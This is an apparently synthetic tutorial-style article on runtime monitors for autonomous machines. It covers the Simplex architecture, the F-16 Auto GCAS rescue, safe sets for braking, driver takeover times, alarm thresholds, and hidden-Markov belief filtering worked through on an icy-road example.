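# Runtime monitors for autonomous systems: hidden states, uncertain behaviour, limited resources and proof of correctness

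## What a runtime monitor does and the four difficulties it faces

A runtime monitor reads observations of a running system and outputs a verdict, such as an alarm or an estimate of risk. Engineers use monitors on aircraft, cars, robots and other machines whose behaviour they cannot fully check in advance. The monitor is usually part of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring it and intervening when needed. A capable but unverified primary controller, which may be a program or a person, normally runs the system. A simple, trusted backup controller takes over when there is danger.

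*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with an incident from May 2016 in which a runtime monitor took over from a human pilot. A student flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert at more than 400 knots lost consciousness in a turn of nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the turn became a dive. In less than ten seconds the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled it to wings level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Engineers had integrated the system on these jets less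 than two years before.

The pilot could not respond to the spoken warnings or the radio calls, but the alarm inside Auto GCAS triggered an automatic manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues note that developers of autonomous systems now want the same kind of automatic safeguard around software controllers.

### Why proof and testing leave a gap

Engineers would prefer to establish that a system is safe before anyone uses it, and one way is to prove it. A model checker, for example, searches the states a design can reach and reports whether any of them is bad. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) explains that this often fails on large systems because they have too many states to search exhaustively. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, as most vehicles do, whether a bad state is reachable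 is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Researchers have made some progress on neural networks with provable safety, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity and changing nature of learned controllers often rule out rigorous guarantees.

The other way is testing, but it would take too long. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). After n hours without a failure, a tester can therefore reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the largest value of p not rejected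 is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate of one in a billion, 3/n must equal 10⁻⁹, so n is 3 billion hours, which is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that no failure occurs. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The figure also assumes that test conditions resemble those of later service and that nobody changes the software in the meantime, since evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Simulation produces hours faster, but they count only to the extent that the simulator matches the world. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the level of reliability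 that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of faults found and repaired, also require excessive testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest".

Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it checks only the execution that is taking place. Sánchez and colleagues describe this as giving up completeness in return for wider use, since executions that never occur go unchecked and nobody has to search through them. A monitor can also be much simpler than the controller it guards, because a mechanism that only has to prevent a crash can ignore the fuel, time, comfort and mission tasks that the controller must weigh. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying such a mechanism gets no harder as the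 controller grows more complex and need not be repeated when the controller changes. Engineers can then concentrate on proving the small component correct, which is feasible.

This argument has limits, some of which Hobbs and colleagues state themselves. They do not present runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. Any guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the system, and no longer holds if the real machine behaves very differently from the model. The claim that a monitor is simple is most convincing when a few well-measured quantities determine the danger, as height, speed and terrain do for a diving jet, but many autonomous systems do not meet this condition. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider monitors even more essential for systems with machine-learning components,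 but in these systems both the software's decisions and its surroundings are hardest to predict.

### The four difficulties

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (Van der Maas and Junges, 2025) lists four difficulties in building a correct monitor for an autonomous or semi-autonomous system.

The system's state is only partly observable. A monitor receives sensor readings, and the same readings may fit several states, some safe and some not. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an autonomous plane on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. Whether the plane should land depends on where the vehicle is. The monitor has only an estimate of that position, which software called a perception module computes from sensor data, and the estimate may be wrong.

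The behaviour of the system, its sensors or both is probabilistic. In the landing example, the perception module's error rate depends on distance. When the plane is far out, the module is quite likely to report a vehicle on the runway when the vehicle is waiting at the side; close to the runway, such errors are much rarer. A monitor that treated every reading as fact would trigger needless go-arounds early in the approach, while one that ignored doubtful readings might let the plane descend towards a vehicle on the runway. The monitor therefore has to weigh each reading by its reliability and combine it with earlier readings.

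The monitor has little time, memory and power. Hobbs and colleagues write that limits on size, weight and power, and the need to withstand vibration and radiation, restrict the computers a vehicle can carry. In aviation, a new safety system may also have to run on older aircraft. Designers may therefore choose a simple avoidance path, such as a climb, a descent or a turn at a fixed rate, instead of the best possible one.

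The last difficulty is that the monitor is itself safety-critical. Auto GCAS can take the controls from a pilot, so a fault in it could destroy an aircraft that was in no danger. Hobbs and colleagues describe what could happen if the inertial navigation system, which tracks the jet's motion and attitude, failed. Given wrong data about which way is up, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore had to add checks that detect such failures and block the rescue manoeuvre.

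For this list van der Maas and Junges cite the survey by Sánchez and colleagues, which collects 47 challenges from seven fields of application, including distributed systems, hardware, privacy and legal contracts. Three items on machines that combine computers with physical parts come close to the list. C7 concerns autonomous systems with learned components, C8 covers state variables that no sensor can observe and sensors that add noise, and C9 covers limits on bandwidth, memory and time. The source of the fourth difficulty is less clear, because none of the 47 items states that the monitor is itself safety-critical and therefore needs extensive validation. The nearest are C4, on monitors that keep working when parts of a distributed system fail, C5, on the validity of their verdicts, and C45, which proposes a compact record that others could use to check that the monitoring was done correctly.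 The fourth difficulty in its present form is therefore best credited to van der Maas and Junges.

### The basic concepts, on an icy road

A toy example from van der Maas and Junges, which they call oversimplified, can introduce most of the terms needed for this subject. A car is in one of three states: on a dry stretch of road, on an icy stretch, or off the road. It starts on a dry stretch. At each step, it moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. From dry, it goes to icy with probability 9/10 and slides off the road with probability 1/10. From icy, it goes to dry with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and slides off with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays off.

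Such a model, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, is a Markov chain. Suppose the monitor cannot read the state directly and relies on a sensor. The sensor reports "dry" on a dry stretch and "icy" on an icy one, but it also reports "icy" when the car has left the road. A Markov chain whose states the monitor can observe only indirectly, through the observations they produce, is a hidden Markov model (HMM). In this example each state always produces the same observation. In other HMMs a state can produce one of several observations, each with a given probability, to represent a noisy sensor. The sequence of observations so far is called the trace.

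After the trace "dry, icy", the monitor cannot tell whether the car is on ice or in a field, but it can assign a probability of 9/10 to ice and 1/10 to the field. This probability distribution over the possible current states, given the trace, is called a belief. If the third reading is "dry", the car must be on the road, because no car in this model returns from the field. If it is "icy" again, three hidden histories fit the trace. The car ends up in the field in two of them, and these account for 13/22 of the three histories' total probability, or about 0.59. The monitor can update its belief after each reading with a short calculation.

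To turn a belief into a single number, the designer attaches a state risk r(s) to each state s. In the example r is 1 off the road and 0 elsewhere. The trace risk is the average of the state risks, weighted by the belief b that the trace τ supports:

R(τ) = Σₛ b(s) · r(s)

So the trace risk is 1/10 after "dry, icy" and 13/22 after "dry, icy, icy". State risk can also include future harm. For the landing plane, Junges and colleagues define it as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps, so a state can be dangerous before anything has gone wrong. Engineers often define risk as probability times severity. Skurka and colleagues use only the probability, but note that the definition extends easily to harms of different severity.

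The word "horizon" has two uses in this literature. In a state risk, it is the number of steps ahead that the risk of a violation covers. In the work of van der Maas and Junges, it is the length of the longest trace for which they require the monitor to be right. The two are independent. For example, a monitor might predict crashes five steps ahead and come with a proof for traces of up to twenty observations.

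An alarm also needs a threshold, and Van der Maas and Junges allow two. The monitor must raise an alarm on a trace whose risk is above the unsafe threshold, and must not raise one on a trace whose risk is below the safe threshold. If the unsafe threshold is higher, traces with a risk between the two are inconclusive and either verdict is acceptable. Failing to raise an alarm on an unsafe trace is a missed alarm, and raising one on a safe trace is a false alarm. A monitor is correct for a given model, thresholds and horizon if it has no missed or false alarms. With both thresholds at 0.25, a correct monitor for the icy road raises no alarm after the trace (dry, icy) but raises one after (dry, icy, icy).

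Under these definitions, whether an alarm is missed or false depends on what the monitor's observations could support, not on the outcome of a particular drive. After dry, icy, the car has left the road one time in ten, but the monitor's silence does not count as a missed alarm, nor is an alarm after dry, icy, icy false, although the car is still on the road in 9 cases out of 22. Hobbs and colleagues use similar terms differently. They define a missed detection as a failure to detect an imminent violation, and a false alarm as a warning when no violation is imminent. The stricter definitions used here make a proof of correctness possible, because a monitor has no information beyond what its sensors reveal. However, a monitor with such a proof may still fail to warn of a real accident.

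Where to set the thresholds depends on whether false alarms or missed dangers do more harm. False alarms reduce trust. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb away from ground that posed no threat, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore kept false alarms very rare. For elevator doors, Hobbs and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed dangers, because the doors must not close on a person, while a needless reopening does little harm and people can usually take the stairs instead.

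Skurka and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of the size of the estimate. They call a monitor ideal if no other monitor with the same observations has a smaller average squared difference between estimated and actual risk. For a known HMM, the ideal monitor outputs the trace risk. A monitor is cautious if its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's. A monitor that always outputs 1 is cautious but useless, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one.

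An HMM needs a probability for every step, but sometimes there is no good data for estimating one, such as how often the driver of a maintenance vehicle crosses in front of a landing plane. Junges and colleagues prefer to leave such choices open by using a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, an MDP offers one or more actions, each of which leads to next states with known probabilities, but the model does not specify how likely each action is. The trace risk then depends on which actions are chosen. Junges and colleagues take the highest risk that any set of choices could produce, as though the driver were trying to cause a collision. This is conservative and makes the calculation considerably harder.

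The device that produces this output can be far simpler than the model. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, some of which mean "alarm", and moves to a next state on each observation. For the icy road, three states are enough. The automaton starts in the first state and returns there whenever it reads "dry". One "icy" takes it to the second state, and another takes it to the third, the alarm state, where it stays as long as the readings are "icy". It therefore raises an alarm exactly when the last two readings were icy. Van der Maas and Junges show that this monitor is correct for a threshold of 0.25 and traces of up to three observations. It calculates no probabilities while the car is moving. It doesn't need to keep track of anything before the latest "dry", because that reading alone shows where the car is. In larger systems a single reading rarely shows so much, and the automaton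 needs more states.

Van der Maas and Junges use an HMM and a small finite automaton to address different difficulties. The HMM handles hidden state and probabilistic behaviour, because it represents both explicitly and gives every trace a definite risk. The automaton addresses the other two, limited resources and validation. Each observation takes one table look-up and memory use never grows, and because the automaton's states are known and finite in number, engineers can compare it against the HMM before anyone relies on it. Only the automaton has to run on board, so the HMM can stay at the design stage, where computing power is plentiful. The approach requires an HMM that adequately describes the system and its sensors, which Van der Maas and Junges assume is given.

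## Turning an alarm into a safe action

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it in time. In runtime assurance, a backup controller usually responds to the alarm. The standard way to connect this controller to the monitor is the Simplex architecture, from the late 1990s.

### The Simplex architecture

Control runs in short cycles, often ten or more per second. In each cycle, the primary controller proposes a command, such as an amount of thrust or a steering angle. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach by the next cycle under this command, and checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there. If so, a switch passes the command to the machine unchanged; otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

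We can show by induction why this works. Suppose the system is in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. If the proposed command leads to another such state, the switch lets it through. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state, which it can handle by assumption. In both cases, the backup can also handle the next state. The argument uses no facts about the primary controller, so the machine stays safe even if the primary has bugs, as Phan, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The argument does assume that the monitor knows the present state, predicts the next one correctly and has a backup that works.

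### States that are safe only for the moment

The monitor must check whether the system can stay safe, not only whether something has already gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues define the constraint set as all states that currently break no rule. Their safe set contains the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely, given the machine's limits. A car moving toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver could stop it in time.

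Their main example makes the boundary exact. A car approaches a wall at speed v from a distance d, and it can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit. Full braking stops it after v units of time at an average speed of v/2, so it needs a distance of v²/2. The car is safe only if this is no more than d, which gives

v² ≤ 2d

At a distance of 8 the highest safe speed is 4, and at a distance of 2 it is 2. The margin h = 2d − v² measures how far inside the boundary the car is. If the car braked fully from now on, it would stop at a distance of h/2 from the wall. Full braking leaves h unchanged, and anything gentler reduces it while the car is moving forward.

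Suppose the car is 8 units from the wall with a speed of 3.9, and control cycles last 0.1 units of time. The margin is 16 − 15.21 = 0.79, so the car is safe. The primary controller commands full acceleration. One cycle later, the car would be 7.605 units from the wall with a speed of 4, and would need 8 units to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command, although the car is not speeding yet and the wall is still far off. The backup controller brakes instead, and the car stops about 0.4 units from the wall.

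A simpler monitor checks only the current state. It must start the backup when h ≤ ε, for some positive ε, because once h reaches zero the next cycle may be too late. During a cycle of length T at full acceleration, h falls by 4vT + 2T², which is about 1.6 here, so ε must be at least that large. In a similar example, Hobbs and colleagues give the condition as h ≥ ε. This must be a slip, since it would run the backup deep inside the safe set and leave the primary in control at the edge. Their own algorithm states the rule correctly, as does *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022): the primary's command passes if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and otherwise the backup's command replaces it.

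### Finding the safe set beforehand or during operation

One formula describes the whole safe set for the car and the wall. Engineers can work it out at the design stage, so the monitor only has to evaluate it. Hobbs and colleagues call this the explicit approach. The methods for finding such formulas do not scale well to systems with many variables. They also tend to produce a set much smaller than the true safe set, so the backup interrupts the primary more often than it needs to.

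The implicit approach replaces the formula with a simulation that runs during operation. From the predicted next state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre for a limited time and checks whether every point on the path obeys the constraints and whether the path ends in a state that the backup can maintain indefinitely. For example, a ground vehicle may stand still in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Because the path ends in such a state, a simulation of a few seconds can establish safety for all later time.

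Auto GCAS, the system that recovered the F-16, works this way. It projects the path of its one recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and begin a recovery at the limit of their comfort. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

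Simulation adapts easily to new surroundings because the monitor needs only an updated map or model. However, it depends on an accurate forecast, and errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre. It also checks the path only at separate points, so in principle the machine could break a constraint between them. Many designs combine the approaches. The larger the set of final states that engineers establish beforehand, the shorter the simulation can be. The implicit approach also tolerates an unreliable backup. If the backup fails to find a safe path in one cycle, the machine can follow the last path that the monitor verified.

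### Handing control back

Once the backup has control, the switch needs a rule for returning it. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the proposed command is acceptable again. Near the edge of the safe set, this can cause chatter, in which control passes back and forth every few cycles, wearing out actuators and jolting passengers. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and some other systems keep it until a person resets them.

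Adjusting the primary's command instead of replacing it can also avoid abrupt changes. Hobbs and colleagues describe active set invariance filtering, which in each cycle finds the command closest to the primary's that satisfies a safety condition. The condition limits how fast the margin h may shrink, and the limit falls to zero at the boundary. If this limit equals h, the car's acceleration must not exceed h/(2v) − 1. At a distance of 8, this allows full acceleration at a speed of 2, allows only about 0.17 at a speed of 3, and requires full braking at a speed of 4. The method needs the derivatives of the safety condition and solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle, so it requires more computation than a switch.

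### When the backup is a person

In a conditionally automated car, the driver backs up the software, whereas in the F-16 a machine backed up the pilot. The software drives until it reaches the limits of its design, then signals the driver, who may be watching a video, to take over. The safe set therefore has to allow for the time before braking begins.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on requests for a driver to take over. They define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Across 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average gives many drivers too little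 time.

In the braking example, a car that keeps a constant speed v for a time T before braking first travels a distance vT, so the condition becomes vT + v²/2 ≤ d. If the units are metres and seconds, a delay of 2.72 seconds lowers the highest safe speed at a distance of 8 metres from 4 to about 2.1 metres per second.

The driver also needs time after the first input. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from real roads of drivers who took over, without being asked to, from assistance systems they were supposed to be supervising. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The median time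 to resolve the conflict was about 2.1 seconds, and Wang and Zhou estimate that roughly a quarter of conflicts lasted longer than five seconds. A driver interrupted by an alarm during another task is unlikely to do better. Because the danger can continue after the handover, a monitor that switches off at that point does so too early.

Liang and colleagues propose that the warning time should equal the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The studies they compare recommend total warning times of 5 to 15 seconds, with averages of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6 seconds for the buffer. These averages imply a warning of nearly 9 seconds, during which a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 240 metres. They are only a rough guide because they come from a few differing experiments. According to one study they review, the common choice of 7 seconds is too short for most drivers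 in real conditions.

Some cars have given drivers far less time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety* describes real-vehicle tests in which one car issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another an average of 0.47 seconds before. A driver with the average takeover time would have responded more than two seconds after the car left its lane.

A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. A monitor that looks further ahead will also be wrong more often, because it has to predict more. When a hazard becomes visible only a second or two in advance, the driver cannot be the only backup, so an automatic manoeuvre, such as slowing down, has to protect the car until the driver is ready.

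### Choosing the threshold

In the braking example the state is known, so the monitor can determine whether the backup needs to act. When the state is hidden, the monitor can only compute a probability. The designer can set the state risk to 1 for every state from which one more cycle under the primary could take the system out of the safe set, and to 0 for all others. The trace risk p is then the probability that the backup needs to act now, and the designer has to choose the threshold for p above which the backup acts.

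The costs of the two possible errors determine this choice. In the following calculations, "false" and "missed" refer to what actually happens, as Hobbs and colleagues use the terms, and not to whether the trace was safe. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, if the backup always prevents the harm. Silence has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is cheaper when p is greater than

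λ = F / (F + M)

For example, suppose that a missed alarm does 99 times as much harm as a false one. The threshold is then 1/100, so the monitor should act even when the danger is only 1% likely. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 1/2. The formula needs an accurate estimate of p, and the harm from each error is hard to measure. A false alarm does more harm than interrupting the task if it leads the operator to switch the system off, as one pilot predicted for Auto GCAS.

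This is more likely because real hazards are rare. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1 in every 10,000 decisions involves a hazard, and that a monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. In a million decisions, the monitor would detect 99 of the 100 hazards and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless cases. Only about 1 in 100 alarms would be real. At ten decisions a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

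A detection rate of 99% is therefore a poor guide to whether an alarm is real. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the loss each kind of mistake would cause. Each of these alarms has a 0.98% chance of being real, just below the 1% threshold in the previous example, so ignoring it would lead to a slightly smaller expected loss. If ignoring a real alarm caused ten times the loss, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and acting on every alarm would be right even though 99 in 100 were needless. An automatic system can act on every alarm if its interventions are mild, but a person who has to respond to each one will probably stop doing so.

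Combining several readings helps more than adjusting the threshold. If an independent reading of the same situation also raised an alarm, the probability of a real hazard would rise from about 1% to almost 50%. But successive readings from one sensor are rarely independent, so a monitor needs a model of how their errors are related before it can combine them.

### Systems without a safe fallback

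Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, or when failure would endanger neither safety nor the mission. A monitor and a backup add expense, parts that can fail and points that an attacker can exploit.

A more basic objection is that some systems have no safe fallback. The inductive safety proof for Simplex starts from a state that the backup can handle, so the architecture guarantees nothing if no such state exists. A delivery robot can stop safely on an empty pavement, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Even Auto GCAS sometimes has no usable fallback, because its requirements forbid automatic recovery during landing, during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do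 not interfere" above preventing collisions.

One reply is that the monitor can keep the system away from states that have no fallback. Phan and colleagues do this for the battery of a small ground rover. When the charge falls to a threshold, the rover turns back to the last power station it visited. The threshold leaves enough charge for the return trip because the backup navigation controller guarantees that going back uses no more energy than coming out did. The primary navigation controller does not guarantee this, so when the mission planner switches to its backup, the navigation component must switch too. Like the speed limit in front of the wall, the battery threshold makes the rover act while it still can. This reduces the rover's range, and if no useful task fits within the smaller range, the objection still applies.

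Another option is to provide several backups, since one may work in a state where another would fail. An experimental system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres, and a common design waits until only one manoeuvre still works, then starts it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested the use of several backups on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a path. The backups were two versions of a path-following controller, a slow one that could recover from more situations and a faster one. The researchers computed in advance the states from which each could recover at different path curvatures. During operation, the monitor let the primary controller continue as long as either backup could recover from the predicted state.

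In simulations of the idealised robot, with a fault that reversed the primary's steering for three seconds, every arrangement kept the robot within the limit. With two backups, the primary could drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a backup took over, a small gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres allowed with the individual backups. The difference between the model and the physical robot was a larger problem. The monitor extrapolated the primary's command over a number of 0.05-second cycles, which Jäger and colleagues call the prediction horizon. One cycle was enough in the idealised simulation, but on the real robot it allowed deviations of up to 11 metres. With ten cycles, either backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but with both, the robot exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a horizon of 15 cycles kept the robot within the limit in every arrangement. The real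 robot's safety therefore depended on a margin the researchers found by trial, because their proof did not cover effects such as wheel slip.

A third option is to raise the alarm earlier, while better actions are still available. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a command can be safe for the vehicle and still ruin its mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or using too much fuel. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects commands that would break either driving-safety limits or mission requirements. In a highway simulator with deliberately faulty commands, it raised the share of successful missions from 0.44 to 0.73 over 108 runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults. The success rate was 0.52 when the monitor looked one step ahead and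 0.72 when it looked four steps ahead, so much of the benefit came from acting early.

The 30 remaining failures support the objection, because in all of them the fallback had started but proved insufficient. Of these, 24 involved a breach of the driving-safety limits. The fallback could only follow the lane and slow down, and 21 of the failures happened in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that better detection alone would not be enough and that the system needs stronger means of recovery.

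An imperfect fallback may still be worth using. If it prevents the harm with probability q, the alarm threshold becomes F / (F + qM). With the invented values of F and M used earlier, a fallback that works half the time raises the threshold from 1% to about 2%, so the monitor should still act on small risks. As q approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100% and the alarm is no longer useful. For any q below 1, however, the Simplex induction no longer holds, and engineers can claim only that the fallback reduces risk.

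## Estimating a hidden state from sensor readings

An alarm threshold is useful only if the monitor can estimate how dangerous the current state is, and some sensor readings do not contain the information needed to do this.

### When a safe run and a dangerous run look the same

A monitor's verdict depends only on the trace. If a safe run and a dangerous run produce the same trace, every monitor must give both the same verdict, so it either raises a false alarm in the safe run or misses the danger in the other. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls such runs indistinguishable and uses them to determine which faults a monitor can detect.

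Suppose a monitor has to detect a hidden fault within D steps. Bollig compares four small systems whose sensor normally gives the same reading at every step. In the first, the reading changes permanently two steps after the fault, so D = 2 is enough. In the second, the fault never affects the readings, so no monitor can detect it, however long it waits. In the third, the sensor gives an empty reading at the moment of the fault and normal readings afterwards. A monitor that counts every step detects this fault at once, but one that records only non-empty readings misses it. In the fourth, the reading always changes eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. A monitor will detect every fault in this system, but perhaps too late for a backup controller to act.

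A system is diagnosable with delay D if, D steps after any fault, every run that fits the trace contains a fault. Bollig proves that a monitor can detect every fault within D steps and stay silent on every fault-free run if and only if the system is diagnosable with delay D. On a fault-free run of such a system, a monitor can also always establish that no fault had occurred as of D steps ago. This could help a switch decide when to return control to the primary controller.

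Engineers can check the condition at the design stage, in time polynomial in the size of the model and D. One way is to run two copies of the model side by side, one with a fault and one without, allowing only pairs of steps that produce the same observation. If the pair can continue for D steps after the fault, the system fails the check, and engineers can use the two runs to find where they need a better sensor. Even in a system that passes, the primary controller stays in charge until the fault is detected. This delay lowers the safe speed when approaching a wall, just as a slow driver's takeover time does.

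Some requirements are also hard to monitor because no finite trace can settle them. Bollig calls a requirement monitorable if every trace has a continuation after which the monitor can give a definite verdict. "The car never leaves the road" is monitorable if a sensor can detect the car leaving. The monitor can then report a violation, but it can never confirm that the car will always stay on the road. "The car keeps returning to the depot" is not monitorable, since any finite trace fits both a car that will keep returning and one that will stop. Even for a monitorable requirement, a verdict may never come. Designers can avoid this problem by defining state risk over a fixed number of steps. For example, whether a crash happens within the next ten steps is always settled ten steps later.

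### Keeping every possible state

When the readings leave several states possible, the monitor can keep all of them. This set estimate begins with every initial state that could have produced the first reading. At each new observation z, the monitor replaces the current set E with

E′ = {s′ : some state s in E can move to s′ in one step, and s′ can produce z}

The new set contains exactly the states in which a run with this trace could end, so it always includes the true state if the model allows for every possible move and sensor error. For models without probabilities, Junges and colleagues define the risk of a trace as the highest risk of any state in the set. Each update takes at most one pass over the model's transitions. With 1,000 states and ten transitions from each, the monitor examines at most 10,000 transitions per observation and stores one mark per state, however long the trace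 becomes.

Engineers could instead compute all possible sets beforehand and link them into a finite automaton, as Bollig does in one construction. But a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million when n is 20.

Set estimates also work for continuous quantities such as distance. For the car approaching a wall, the highest safe speed at distance d is √(2d), which is 4 when d is 8. If the 8 is a sensor reading with an error of at most 2, the true distance may be anything from 6 to 10. The car must be able to stop even if the distance is only 6, so the highest safe speed falls to √12, or about 3.5.

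Earlier readings can recover some of this loss. If the car moves exactly 1 unit closer, the possible distances become 5 to 9. Suppose the sensor now reads 6, which by itself would allow 4 to 8. Only distances from 5 to 8 fit both readings, so the highest safe speed is √10, or about 3.2. A monitor that used only the latest reading would have to allow for a distance of 4 and limit the speed to about 2.8.

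When no state fits all the readings, the model or the assumed limit on sensor error is wrong. The monitor should treat this as a fault, because it no longer has any basis for calling the car safe.

### Weighing the possible states

A set estimate treats unlikely possibilities the same as likely ones. This matters a great deal in van der Maas and Junges's icy-road example, where the sensor reads "icy" both on ice and off the road.

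After "dry, icy", the set estimate contains the states ice and off the road. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set contains a dangerous state, it will raise one at every "icy" reading, although the car is still on the road nine times in ten after the first "icy" reading. If it waits until every state in the set is dangerous, it will never raise an alarm, because a car that stays on the ice produces the same readings as one in a field. The icy road is therefore not diagnosable for any delay D.

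Probabilities allow a rule between these extremes. The standard method, forward filtering, updates the belief b after each observation in three operations. The monitor first predicts where the system will be one step later, using the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′:

predicted(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, s′)

It then multiplies each predicted probability by O(s′, z), the probability that state s′ produces the observation z that has just arrived. These products usually add up to less than 1, so the monitor divides each of them by their total:

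b′(s′) = predicted(s′) · O(s′, z) / Σᵤ predicted(u) · O(u, z)

Van der Maas and Junges define trace risk through whole hidden histories. For each history π that fits the trace τ, they take its probability given the trace and multiply it by the risk of its last state:

R(τ) = Σ Pr(π | τ) · r(last state of π)

The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the trace. The filter avoids listing them by merging all histories that end in the same state. Junges and colleagues show by induction that averaging the state risks under the filter's belief gives the same number as listing the histories would.

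In the icy-road example, the monitor initially assigns probability 1 to the car being on a dry stretch. The first "icy" reading leaves the predicted probabilities at 9/10 for ice and 1/10 for off the road, because both states produce that reading. From ice, the car reaches a dry stretch with probability 1/2, and stays on ice or slides off the road with probability 1/4 each. Before the second reading, the monitor therefore predicts a dry stretch with probability 9/10 · 1/2 = 9/20, ice with 9/10 · 1/4 = 9/40 and off the road with 1/10 + 9/10 · 1/4 = 13/40. The second "icy" reading rules out the dry stretch. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 11/20, gives 9/22 for ice and 13/22 for off the road. The table continues the calculation for two more "icy" readings. Each row shows the prediction just before the last reading and the risk just after it.

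| Trace | Predicted dry | Predicted ice | Predicted off road | Trace risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, icy | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| dry, icy, icy | 9/20 | 9/40 | 13/40 | 13/22 ≈ 0.59 |
| dry, icy, icy, icy | 9/44 | 9/88 | 61/88 | 61/70 ≈ 0.87 |
| dry, icy, icy, icy, icy | 9/140 | 9/280 | 253/280 | 253/262 ≈ 0.97 |

The risk that the car has left the road approaches 1 as the "icy" readings continue, but never reaches it. A single "dry" reading returns the risk to 0.

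The filter can also handle a missing reading: the monitor makes its prediction as usual and skips the weighting. If the third reading in "dry, icy, ?, icy" is lost, the trace risk at the end is 0.48. It would have been 0.87 if that reading had been received as "icy" and 0.10 if it had been received as "dry". *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes an early method in which the monitor samples only some of a computer program's events and uses an HMM of the program to fill the gaps.

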